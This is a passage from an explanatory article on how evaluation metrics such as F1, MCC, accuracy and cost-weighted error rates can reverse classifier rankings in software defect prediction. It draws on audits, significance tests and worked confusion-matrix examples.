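| ManualDown | 1 | 6 |
| CLA | 2 | 3 |
| Bellwether | 2 | 4 |
| EASC_E | 2 | 2 |
| SC | 2 | 3 |
| FCM | 2 | 3 |
| ManualUp | 3 | 1 |

The eight models form 28 pairs. Seventeen pairs differ clearly under ROI, and recall@20% reverses the order of all 17. Another eight differ clearly only under recall@20%, and the remaining three are unclear under both metrics. This case was chosen to illustrate that the two metrics rank models differently, so it is probably more extreme than most.

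### How often rankings change in defect prediction

Moussa and Sarro (2022), in *On the Use of Evaluation Measures for Defect Prediction Studies*, examined 111 defect prediction studies from 2010 to 2020. More than half used either a single measure or a set of measures that are prone to bias on imbalanced data. Moussa and Sarro then ranked popular defect prediction models under several measures to see how much the choice of measure matters.

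They ranked the models in two ways, by the Wilcoxon test and by an effect size called A12. A12 is the chance that a randomly chosen metric score from one classifier is higher than a randomly chosen one from another, with ties counted as half. AUC is the same calculation applied to the scores of positive and negative cases. *On The Effectiveness of One-Class Support Vector Machine in Different Defect Prediction Scenarios* (2022) uses A12 alongside the Wilcoxon test because a significant difference may still be too small to matter.

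The measures ranked the models differently in 82% of cases by the Wilcoxon test and 85% by A12. These rates can be much higher than the 22% reversal rate for pairs because a ranking stays the same only if every pair in it keeps its order. Five classifiers form ten pairs, and if each pair agreed independently 78% of the time, all ten would agree only 0.78¹⁰, or 8%, of the time.

Real pairs are not independent, because a classifier that moves up or down a ranking affects several pairs at once. If 22% of pairs are reversed on average, the share of identical rankings could be anywhere from 0% to 78%. It would be 78% if the metrics gave exactly opposite rankings in 22% of cases and identical ones in the rest. The Mallows model, a standard model of rankings, gives a more realistic estimate. It assumes that each additional reversed pair makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. The table uses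 this model with the same 22% average reversal rate.

| Classifiers | Pairs | Identical rankings, independent pairs | Identical rankings, Mallows model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 23% | 28% |
| 5 | 10 | 8% | 13% |
| 6 | 15 | 2% | 6% |

With five classifiers and a pairwise reversal rate of 22%, the Mallows model implies that rankings differ in 87% of cases. Moussa and Sarro's 82% is compatible with that reversal rate but doesn't confirm it, because they used more measures than F1 and MCC, and their rankings depend on statistical tests.

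Moussa and Sarro conclude that, in most cases, a technique that looks better than others under one measure becomes worse under another. The 82% figure alone doesn't support this, because a ranking also changes if the two weakest models swap places or if only one measure shows a clear difference. Moussa and Sarro also report average "rank disruption" of 61% to 90%, depending on the measure, which suggests that the changes went well beyond an occasional swap. Splitting the 82% into full reversals and lost significance would show how many of the changes could mislead someone choosing a model.

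### Whether the winner changes

Readers often want to know only which method performed best. *FILM* counts two metrics as concordant if the same method wins under both, and it introduces a grid of pie charts, one for each pair of metrics, to show the results. The filled part of each pie shows the share of experiments in which the two metrics are concordant, and its slices show which methods won. The pies on the diagonal show how often each method wins under a single metric.

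The paper compares techniques for training on imbalanced data using eight metrics. With random forests on COVID-19 patient records, two metrics had different winners 66% of the time on average (99% interval 52% to 79%). With logistic regression on the Phoneme data set, the figure was 52% (39% to 66%). The paper concludes that these metrics aren't reliable for choosing the best technique.

The chance level for these rates differs from the 50% that applies to pairs. If seven techniques were equally likely to win, two unrelated metrics would have different winners 86% of the time. The metrics in the paper therefore agree more often than chance, but still not very often. The plots have no category for a near-tie, so a lead of 0.001 counts as a win. Each experiment seems to cover a single cross-validation fold, so noise probably changes some of the winners.

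A significance test can show that a change of winner means little. Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADENGBENCH*, tested eight AI models on writing programs for computer-aided design. L0 is the share of programs that run and produce a valid solid object, and L1 is the share whose object also meets engineering requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on L0 with 58.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash came first on L1 with 30.0%, but neither lead over the second-place model was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The winner therefore changes with the measure if the rule is to pick the highest score, but neither measure has a winner if the rule requires a significant lead over the runner-up.

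### Similar counts can hide different pairs

Papers often summarise significance tests by the number of pairs with a clear difference. Singh and colleagues found 17 such pairs out of 28 on L0, 18 on L1 and 16 on L2-Z, which tests whether a design responds correctly when one of its parameters changes. These similar counts don't establish that the measures agree, because a count doesn't show which pairs differ.

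Two sets of 17 and 18 pairs, both drawn from the same 28, must share at least seven pairs and can share as many as 17. There may be no pair that is significant on all three measures, because 11, 10 and 12 pairs showed no clear difference on the three tests, and these add up to 33, enough to cover all 28 pairs.

By our count, five of the 28 pairs change order between L0 and L1. For example, GPT-5.2 scored below GLM-4.6V on L0 (41.3% against 47.3%) but above it on L1 (22.0% against 13.3%). We can't tell from the totals whether any of the five is a full reversal or whether the differences are too small to be clear. On a fourth measure, of simulated physical behaviour, no pair differed significantly. Singh and colleagues attribute this to insufficient evidence and caution against reading it as equal performance.

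Information retrieval researchers use the number of significant pairs as a measure of a metric's "discriminative power". *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches* (2023) reports it for precision among the top 100 results and for average precision. On one collection of web pages, 218 of 406 pairs of search systems differed significantly under precision and 211 under average precision, but as few as 23 pairs could be significant under both. On another collection, the counts were 61 and 320 of 2,016, so at least 259 pairs must be significant under average precision alone. Very different counts therefore prove that significance depends on the metric, while similar counts leave the question open. A table of all nine combinations of outcomes for each pair of metrics would answer it.

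### A comparison without a metric

Researchers can also test whether any reasonable metric could reverse a comparison between two search systems. Moffat and Mackenzie (2023) do this in *How Much Freedom Does An Effectiveness Metric Really Have?* by counting relevant documents from the top of each results page. If one page has at least as many as the other at every depth, no reasonable metric can score it lower. This resembles dominance between classifiers. If each page is ahead at some depth, metrics can disagree. For example, one page might have a relevant result in first place and none in the next two, while another has relevant results only in second and third place. A metric that rewards finding the first relevant result quickly scores the first page higher, but one that counts relevant results scores the second higher.

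Moffat and Mackenzie applied this method to 110 search systems from a 2004 competition with 249 queries. They compared pages of the top ten results and found that metrics could disagree about which of two pages was better in only 17% of comparisons. One page was at least as good as the other in 75%, and the two were identical in relevance in 8%.

To compare two systems over all the queries, they used a sign test, which checks whether one system has the better page significantly more often. The test leaves out queries where the pages are identical or where metrics can disagree about which page is better. In one comparison, the first system had the better page on 109 queries and the second on 81, which gives a p-value of 0.0499. The pages were identical on 23 queries, and metrics could favour either system on the other 36. If a metric favoured the second system on all 36, that system would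 lead by 117 to 109.

The first system scored higher on all six metrics. Its lead was significant under precision (p = 0.017) and NDCG (p = 0.027), but not under average precision or two versions of rank-biased precision.

The sign test and the metric-based tests agreed on whether the difference was significant for at least three quarters of the 5,995 pairs of systems, and for 90% or more with some combinations of metric and test. The table shows the results for precision in the top ten with a t-test. We calculated its bottom row from the percentages in the paper.

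| | Sign test significant | Sign test not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Precision significant | 67.4% | 7.5% |
| Precision not significant | 4.0% | 21.1% |

The two tests agreed on 88.5% of pairs. Because each found a difference in more than 70% of them, they would have agreed on about 61% even if their results were unrelated.

Moffat and Mackenzie suggest that researchers choose one metric to suit the users of a search system and add the sign test as a check, instead of reporting many metrics. They warn that a significant sign test does not guarantee the same result under every metric, because the test leaves out the queries where metrics can conflict, and the pages it counts as better may still tie under some metrics.

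### Testing several metrics at once

Multivariate tests compare two classifiers on several metrics together. Yıldız and Alpaydın (2014), in *Multivariate Comparison of Classification Algorithms*, use Hotelling's T² test, which extends the paired t-test to more than one measure. For each of k cross-validation folds, they subtract one classifier's scores from the other's. If d is the list of average differences and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances, the test statistic is

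T² = k × dᵀS⁻¹d

Using the covariances lets the test detect differences that separate tests miss. Suppose that over ten folds one classifier leads by an average of 0.018 in recall and trails by an average of 0.018 in precision. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.03 on each metric and a correlation of 0.5. Each t-statistic has an absolute value of about 1.9, below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level, but T² is 14.4, well above the required 10.0. When the differences in recall and precision usually rise and fall together, a lead on one metric and a deficit on the other are unlikely to be due to chance.

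Yıldız and Alpaydın compared seven algorithms on four biological data sets, repeating each comparison ten times for a total of 840. They checked whether a test on one combined score missed differences in its two components.

| Result | Error rate against recall and false positive rate | F1 against precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests significant | 75.93% | 66.78% |
| Only the multivariate test | 14.75% | 24.07% |
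| Only the single-metric test | 1.52% | 1.69% |
| Neither test | 7.80% | 7.46% |

In about three quarters of the cases where F1 showed no clear difference (24.07/31.53), the test on precision and recall found one. Classifiers with no clear difference in F1 therefore often made different kinds of errors. In one example, a random forest and a support vector machine had similar F1 scores and recall, but the random forest had higher precision.

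A significant multivariate result doesn't show which classifier is better, because one may have higher precision and the other higher recall. Yıldız and Alpaydın therefore follow such a result with separate tests to find the source of the difference. For more than two algorithms, they first use multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) to check whether any differ, then compare them in pairs.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) instead tests whether classifiers can be ordered using accuracy, AUC and the Brier score together over many data sets. Some pairs remain unordered because neither classifier dominates the other. A paper using this method could name a best classifier only if the metrics jointly supported the choice.

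## Whether a reversed verdict is a wrong result

When F1 favours one classifier and MCC favours the other, at most one of the metrics can be right for a given user, but the conflict doesn't show which, if either. Yao and Shepperd call the reversals they counted, about 22% of published comparisons, "erroneous" results. That conclusion follows only if MCC ranks the classifiers correctly whenever the two metrics disagree.

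### The case for trusting MCC

Yao and Shepperd prefer MCC because it uses all four confusion-matrix counts and because random guessing scores zero on average at any prevalence. Like any correlation, MCC also serves as an effect size, and its square multiplied by the number of cases is the chi-squared statistic. For classifier A in the first section, an MCC of 0.492 on 1,000 cases gives a chi-squared of about 242, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

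Chicco and Jurman made a related argument in 2020, stressing that a classifier has to do well on both classes to get a high MCC. The formula bears them out. MCC can't exceed

√(recall × specificity × precision × negative predictive value)

where the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative. An MCC of 0.9 therefore requires each of the four rates to be at least 0.81. F1 gives no such guarantee, as the near-perfect F1 scores on Log4j showed.

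These are good reasons to use MCC for deciding whether a classifier is useful at all. They matter less when choosing between two classifiers on the same data, where F1 does reflect overall performance, as Lavazza and Morasca accept.

Correcting F1 for chance doesn't always change which classifier scores higher either. Classifier A flags 120 cases, and flagging 120 at random would find 12 positives on average, for an F1 of 0.109. B flags 36, which gives a chance F1 of 0.053. Subtracting these baselines from the actual F1 scores leaves A at 0.436 and B at 0.418, so something other than chance correction must explain why B scores higher on MCC.

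Chance correction matters more when classifiers are close to guessing. Destefanis and colleagues report that 16 of 33 studies in Yao and Shepperd's review had at least one result worse than random. In the 20-component example from Yao and Shepperd's first paper, F1 is higher for a classifier that does worse than guessing, and MCC is higher for one that matches guessing. Both are poor choices, because however misses are weighted against false alarms, the better of flagging all 20 components and flagging none would do at least as well as either classifier.

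### What the errors cost

Hand and colleagues reject the idea that a metric can be right or wrong in itself. Critics fault F1 for ignoring true negatives and chance, but they call these "properties" of the metric, which may or may not suit a given purpose. They also think that one kind of error is more serious than the other in most problems, and they describe a weighted error rate for such cases:

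[k × FN + (1 − k) × FP] / n

A miss then counts k/(1 − k) times as much as a false alarm.

For example, A has 40 misses and 60 false alarms, and B has 68 misses and 4 false alarms. If a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm, A's weighted error total is 40m + 60 and B's is 68m + 4. A has the lower total when 28m is greater than 56, that is, when a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. The table also includes the two rules that need no classifier.

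| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | A | B | Flag nothing | Flag everything | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 | 100 | 900 | B |
| 2 | 140 | 140 | 200 | 900 | A and B tie |
| 5 | 260 | 344 | 500 | 900 | A |
| 10 | 460 | 684 | 1,000 | 900 | A |
| 30 | 1,260 | 2,044 | 3,000 | 900 | Flag everything |

B is the best option if a miss costs between one eighth of a false alarm and two false alarms, and A is the best if it costs between two and 21. Above 21, checking every file is better than using either classifier. A scores higher on F1 and B scores higher on MCC, so each metric ranks the worse classifier higher for some users. Lavazza and Morasca note that releasing a defective module in safety-critical software typically costs far more than checking a sound one. For a team building such software, F1 is probably the better guide here.

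The metrics can swap roles in other cases. Among the classifiers used earlier to illustrate contour lines, one finds 61 positives with 79 false alarms and another finds 75 with 125. The first has the higher F1 and the second has the higher MCC. The second has 14 more true positives and 46 more false alarms, so a team should follow MCC here if it considers a miss more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

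Every reversal between F1 and MCC involves a trade-off like this, provided that both scores come from the same confusion matrix. The two classifiers are equally good if a miss is r times as harmful as a false alarm, where r is the number of extra false alarms divided by the number of extra true positives. The classifier with the higher F1 is better on one side of r and the one with the higher MCC is better on the other, so nobody can say which metric is wrong about a reversal without knowing something about the relative harm of the two errors.

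Yao and Shepperd list as a limitation of their study that they treat the two kinds of error as equally serious. Under that assumption, the best classifier is the one with the fewest errors, and so the highest accuracy, but a different classifier may have the highest MCC. On the test set with 100 positives and 900 negatives, a classifier that finds 40 positives with 20 false alarms makes 80 errors and has an MCC of 0.477. One that finds all 100 positives with 200 false alarms makes 200 errors, two and a half times as many, but has a higher MCC of 0.509.

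MCC can penalise misses more heavily than false alarms, as F1 does. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, 40 misses and 60 false alarms give an MCC of 0.492, while 60 misses and 40 false alarms give 0.393. Lavazza and Morasca describe MCC as perfectly symmetrical between the two errors, which might suggest that it suits problems where both are equally serious. Swapping the values of FN and FP does leave MCC unchanged if TP and TN stay the same, but it also changes the number of positives, which is fixed for a given test set.

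### Metrics that fit no fixed costs

*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) argues from decision theory that F1 and MCC are unsuitable for ranking classifiers. If each of the four outcomes in the confusion matrix has a fixed value to the user, the average value per case is the sum of the outcomes' shares, weighted by those values. Any metric that isn't equivalent to this sum will rank some pairs of classifiers wrongly. Accuracy and recall are weighted sums of this kind, so each ranks classifiers correctly for some users, but F1 and MCC misrank some pairs whatever the values are, because neither is equivalent to such a sum.

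As F1 rises, one extra true positive offsets fewer false alarms. If F1 measured how much each error matters, a missed bug would matter less, relative to a false alarm, as the classifier got better.

To estimate how often metrics misrank classifiers, Dyrland and colleagues simulated a million pairs with a wide range of outcome values and prevalences. Accuracy ranked 8.7% of pairs wrongly, the lowest rate of any common metric they tested. Using rough estimates of the true outcome values, with errors of about a tenth of the scale, reduced this to 4%. Accuracy did well partly because the simulated values were as likely to make one kind of error more serious as the other. It would probably do less well in fields where misses are nearly always worse than false alarms. But the simulation suggests that an imprecise estimate of the outcome values can be more useful than a standard metric.

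Researchers who publish a benchmark may not know how their readers weigh the two kinds of error. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging over a plausible range of weights. They compared models that predict breast cancer risk, which doctors use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. The recommended risk threshold for offering it ranges from 1.66% to 3%. A threshold of 3% implies that failing to treat someone who will develop cancer is about 32 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, and a threshold of 1.66% implies that it is about 59 times as bad.

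One of their models, trained with an internal threshold of 2%, had a much worse Brier score than the standard version when they averaged over all possible costs (0.0415 against 0.0263, where lower is better). Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, it did better than every other model they tested. Excluding implausible costs therefore reversed the choice of model, even though the metric stayed the same.

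The same approach works for A and B. A team that considers a miss between 3 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm can choose A without settling on a figure. A range of 1 to 5 includes the break-even point, so Dyrland and colleagues would use the expected value of the ratio. If every value in that range is equally likely, the expected value is 3, which still favours A.

### When both metrics favour the wrong classifier

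Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that a result is right, any more than a reversal proves that it is wrong. Dyrland and colleagues illustrate this with an invented factory that sorts electronic components into long-lasting and short-lived. The table shows two candidate classifiers, with long-lasting components as the positive class.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived components labelled long-lasting | 15% | 18% |
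| Long-lasting components labelled short-lived | 23% | 7% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| MCC | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Average gain per component | 3.5 | −3.5 |

F1, MCC, accuracy and precision all favour the second classifier by a wide margin, but it loses money because putting a short-lived component in a device that needs a long-lasting one causes expensive damage. This error costs ten times as much as the opposite one. The comparison would count as concordant in an agreement rate.

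The example also counts against the advice of Parker (2013), whom Hand and colleagues discuss, to choose a metric that rarely disagrees with all the established ones. In the factory, that rule would have favoured the metrics that ranked the loss-making classifier higher.

F1 and MCC depend on the same labels, test set and code, so comparing the two metrics can't reveal faults in any of these. One common fault is leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. Destefanis and colleagues cite Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), who found that complex models often fail to beat simple ones such as logistic regression once researchers correct such faults.

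Leakage can make metrics agree more often. Suppose logistic regression finds 60 of 100 bugs with 60 false alarms, and a random forest finds 50 with 70 false alarms on new files. But the published test includes copies of training files that the forest has memorised, so there it finds 70 bugs with 40 false alarms. Because the forest now finds more bugs with fewer false alarms than logistic regression, accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and MCC all favour it, although logistic regression is better on both counts when the files are new.

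Wrong labels can have a similar effect. If the labelling procedure tends to mark large files as buggy, a classifier that flags large files will do well under every metric. Tuning on test data can also mislead. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and keeps the one that does best on the test set will usually inflate both its F1 and its MCC.

Having several metrics does help to expose inconsistent results. Scores from the same confusion matrix must be arithmetically consistent, so an impossible combination reveals a mistake even if the metrics favour the same classifier. According to Destefanis and colleagues, Fazekas and Kovács (2024) applied such checks to 100 highly cited papers in medical image processing and found inconsistencies in about 30%. An earlier audit of defect prediction, which shares many researchers with the 2026 audit, found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers.

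### Robust, reproducible, replicable and valid

A published result can be reliable in one sense and unreliable in another. Destefanis and colleagues call a result reproducible if the same data and procedure give the same result again, and replicable if a new study gives consistent results. The table adds two other properties that readers might mean when they ask whether they can trust a result.

| Property | How to test it |
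|---|---|
| Robustness to the metric | Apply a different metric to the same predictions |
| Reproducibility | Repeat the procedure on the same data |
| Replicability | Run a new study with different data or conditions |
| Validity | Check that the experiment supports the claim, for example that the labels are correct and the test files were new to the classifier |

Sign concordance tests only robustness to the metric. The random forest's win in the leakage example is robust, and anyone who reran the same code on the same files would reproduce it, but it isn't valid. The reversal between A and B is equally easy to reproduce, and the experiment behind it is sound. A paper that shares neither data nor code may be correct, but outsiders can't confirm that.

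### What the 2026 audit found

Destefanis and colleagues audited reliability in defect prediction more broadly, checking 101 papers for nine kinds of problem, with two reviewers reading each paper. They found 427 problems, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none.

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| No link to the code | 82 |
| Use of a problematic metric (F1 or accuracy) | 68 |
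| Average results without a measure of spread | 59 |
| Paper behind a paywall | 50 |
| No comparison with guessing | 43 |
| Low reproducibility score | 42 |
| No link to the data | 34 |
| No clear test on unseen data | 31 |
| Many significance tests without correction | 18 |

Some of these problems are much more serious than others. A paywall makes a paper harder to check but doesn't affect its results. Without a test on unseen data, however, a classifier that has memorised its training data can win under any metric. Of the 31 papers without a clear test of this kind, 24 seem not to have used one, and the other seven were unclear.

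Uncorrected significance tests can also produce false findings. The papers that used such tests ran a median of 24 tests each. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, that many tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 71% of the time. Checking whether F1 and MCC agree would not reveal these false positives.

Two papers contained garbled phrases such as "novel insects" for "new bugs", a typical sign that someone ran the text through a translator to hide plagiarism. If the results in such a paper are invented, agreement between its metrics is meaningless.

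The 68 papers with a problematic metric are weaker evidence. The reviewers counted F1 as a problem unless a paper warned that it could mislead, and they cite Yao and Shepperd's 2021 paper in support. Shepperd also co-wrote the audit, so it does not independently confirm the case against F1. The reviewers describe their criteria as beyond dispute, but Hand and colleagues would want to know what each paper was trying to measure. Without this category, 359 problems remain, or about 3.6 per paper.

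The audit's figures on metric use don't depend on that dispute. Only 58 of the 97 papers on classifiers used a metric, such as AUC or MCC, on which guessing has a fixed score.

Even shared data and code can disappear. Of the 67 papers with links, 24 had at least one broken link. The median paper scored about 14 on a scale of 27 yes-or-no questions about whether others could repeat the work.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the scores

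Researchers can also calculate several metrics and report the one that favours their method. Hand and colleagues quote Parker's warning that the abundance of metrics makes this possible, but they give no estimate of how often it happens.

The agreement rate indicates how much a researcher could gain by reporting whichever metric looks better. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, so that F1 and MCC each favour it half the time. If the metrics agree on 78% of comparisons, both favour the new method in 39%, both favour the old one in 39%, and they conflict in the remaining 22%. The researcher could then claim a win in 61% of comparisons instead of 50%.

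With three metrics, each pair of which agrees 78% of the time, the chance that at least one favours the new method rises to about 67%. When the three metrics are not unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the metrics conflict in 3 × 22%/2, or 33%, of comparisons. All three favour the old method in half of the remaining 67%. Choosing the metric therefore gives a moderate advantage by itself, but researchers can combine it with a favourable choice of data sets, thresholds and baselines.

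Readers can't detect this from the metric the paper reports. A researcher can rule it out by choosing the metric before running the experiment and recording the choice publicly. Hand and colleagues recommend that papers always state the criteria for choosing a metric and explain how it fits the aim. A reader can then judge whether the explanation makes sense, even without proof of when the researcher made the choice.

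### Reading a paper that reports only F1

If a paper reports only F1 scores, a reader can tell which classifier did better on F1 but not what kinds of error it made. Yao and Shepperd advise readers to look at the size of the difference and its confidence interval, and to ignore statistical significance. A large lead is less likely to reverse under MCC, but the leading classifier can still be the wrong one for a particular team, as in the factory example.

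Knowing the prevalence sometimes helps narrow the range of MCC values consistent with a given F1. Lavazza and Morasca examined a 2020 paper by Deng and colleagues that tested a method on 11 software projects. For the project Xerces, an F1 of 0.638 with 15.3% defective files implies an MCC between 0.57 and 0.65, so the method clearly worked. (Their table gives 0.61 as the upper limit, but their formula gives 0.65.) For Velocity, an F1 of 0.519 with 66.4% defective files allows an MCC anywhere from −0.48 to 0.39, so the published figures don't show whether the method was useful or worse than guessing.

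If the paper also gives recall and the size of each class, a reader can recover the whole confusion matrix. Lavazza and Morasca demonstrate this with one of their own earlier papers, which reported an F1 of 0.88 and a recall of 0.94 on a project with 43 modules, 16 of them defective:

1. Precision is F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1), or 0.83.
2. True positives are 0.94 × 16, or 15, which leaves one miss.
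3. The number of flagged modules is 15/0.83, or 18, so three are false alarms.
4. The other 24 modules are true negatives, and MCC is 0.81.

The MCC values recovered in this way matched those published in an extended version of the paper. After doing the same for two classifiers, a reader can divide the extra false alarms by the extra true positives to find how many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be for the classifiers to be equally good. If one classifier dominates the other, it is better however the two errors are weighted.

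### Publishing the confusion matrices

Readers wouldn't need to reconstruct anything if papers published their confusion matrices, as Yao and Shepperd, Lavazza and Morasca, and the 2026 audit all recommend. Readers who reject these papers' view of F1 could use the same counts to calculate a weighted error rate with their own costs.

Reporting the confusion matrix counts would take little space. The typical paper in the audit prints 150 scores, three for each of 50 combinations of method and data set. True positives and false positives for the same combinations come to 100 numbers, and the sizes of the two classes in each of the ten data sets add 20. Those 120 numbers are enough to compute accuracy, F1, MCC and any other metric based on the confusion matrix.

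The field-wide rate of 22% is a poor substitute for the two confusion matrices, because it is at best the chance that MCC would reverse a comparison picked at random from similar papers. The matrices show whether MCC reverses this particular comparison, how many misses and false alarms each classifier makes, and which users should prefer each one. Researchers could also use published matrices to recalculate the field-wide rate for any pair of metrics, instead of relying on the few papers that report both.

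Confusion matrices can't reveal leakage or wrong labels, and they don't show how a classifier would perform at another threshold. They also count missed bugs without regard to severity and false alarms without regard to how long each takes to check. Publishing the score and true label for each file would solve some of these problems, because readers could then try other thresholds, calculate AUC, and weight each missed bug by its severity and each false alarm by the size of the file.
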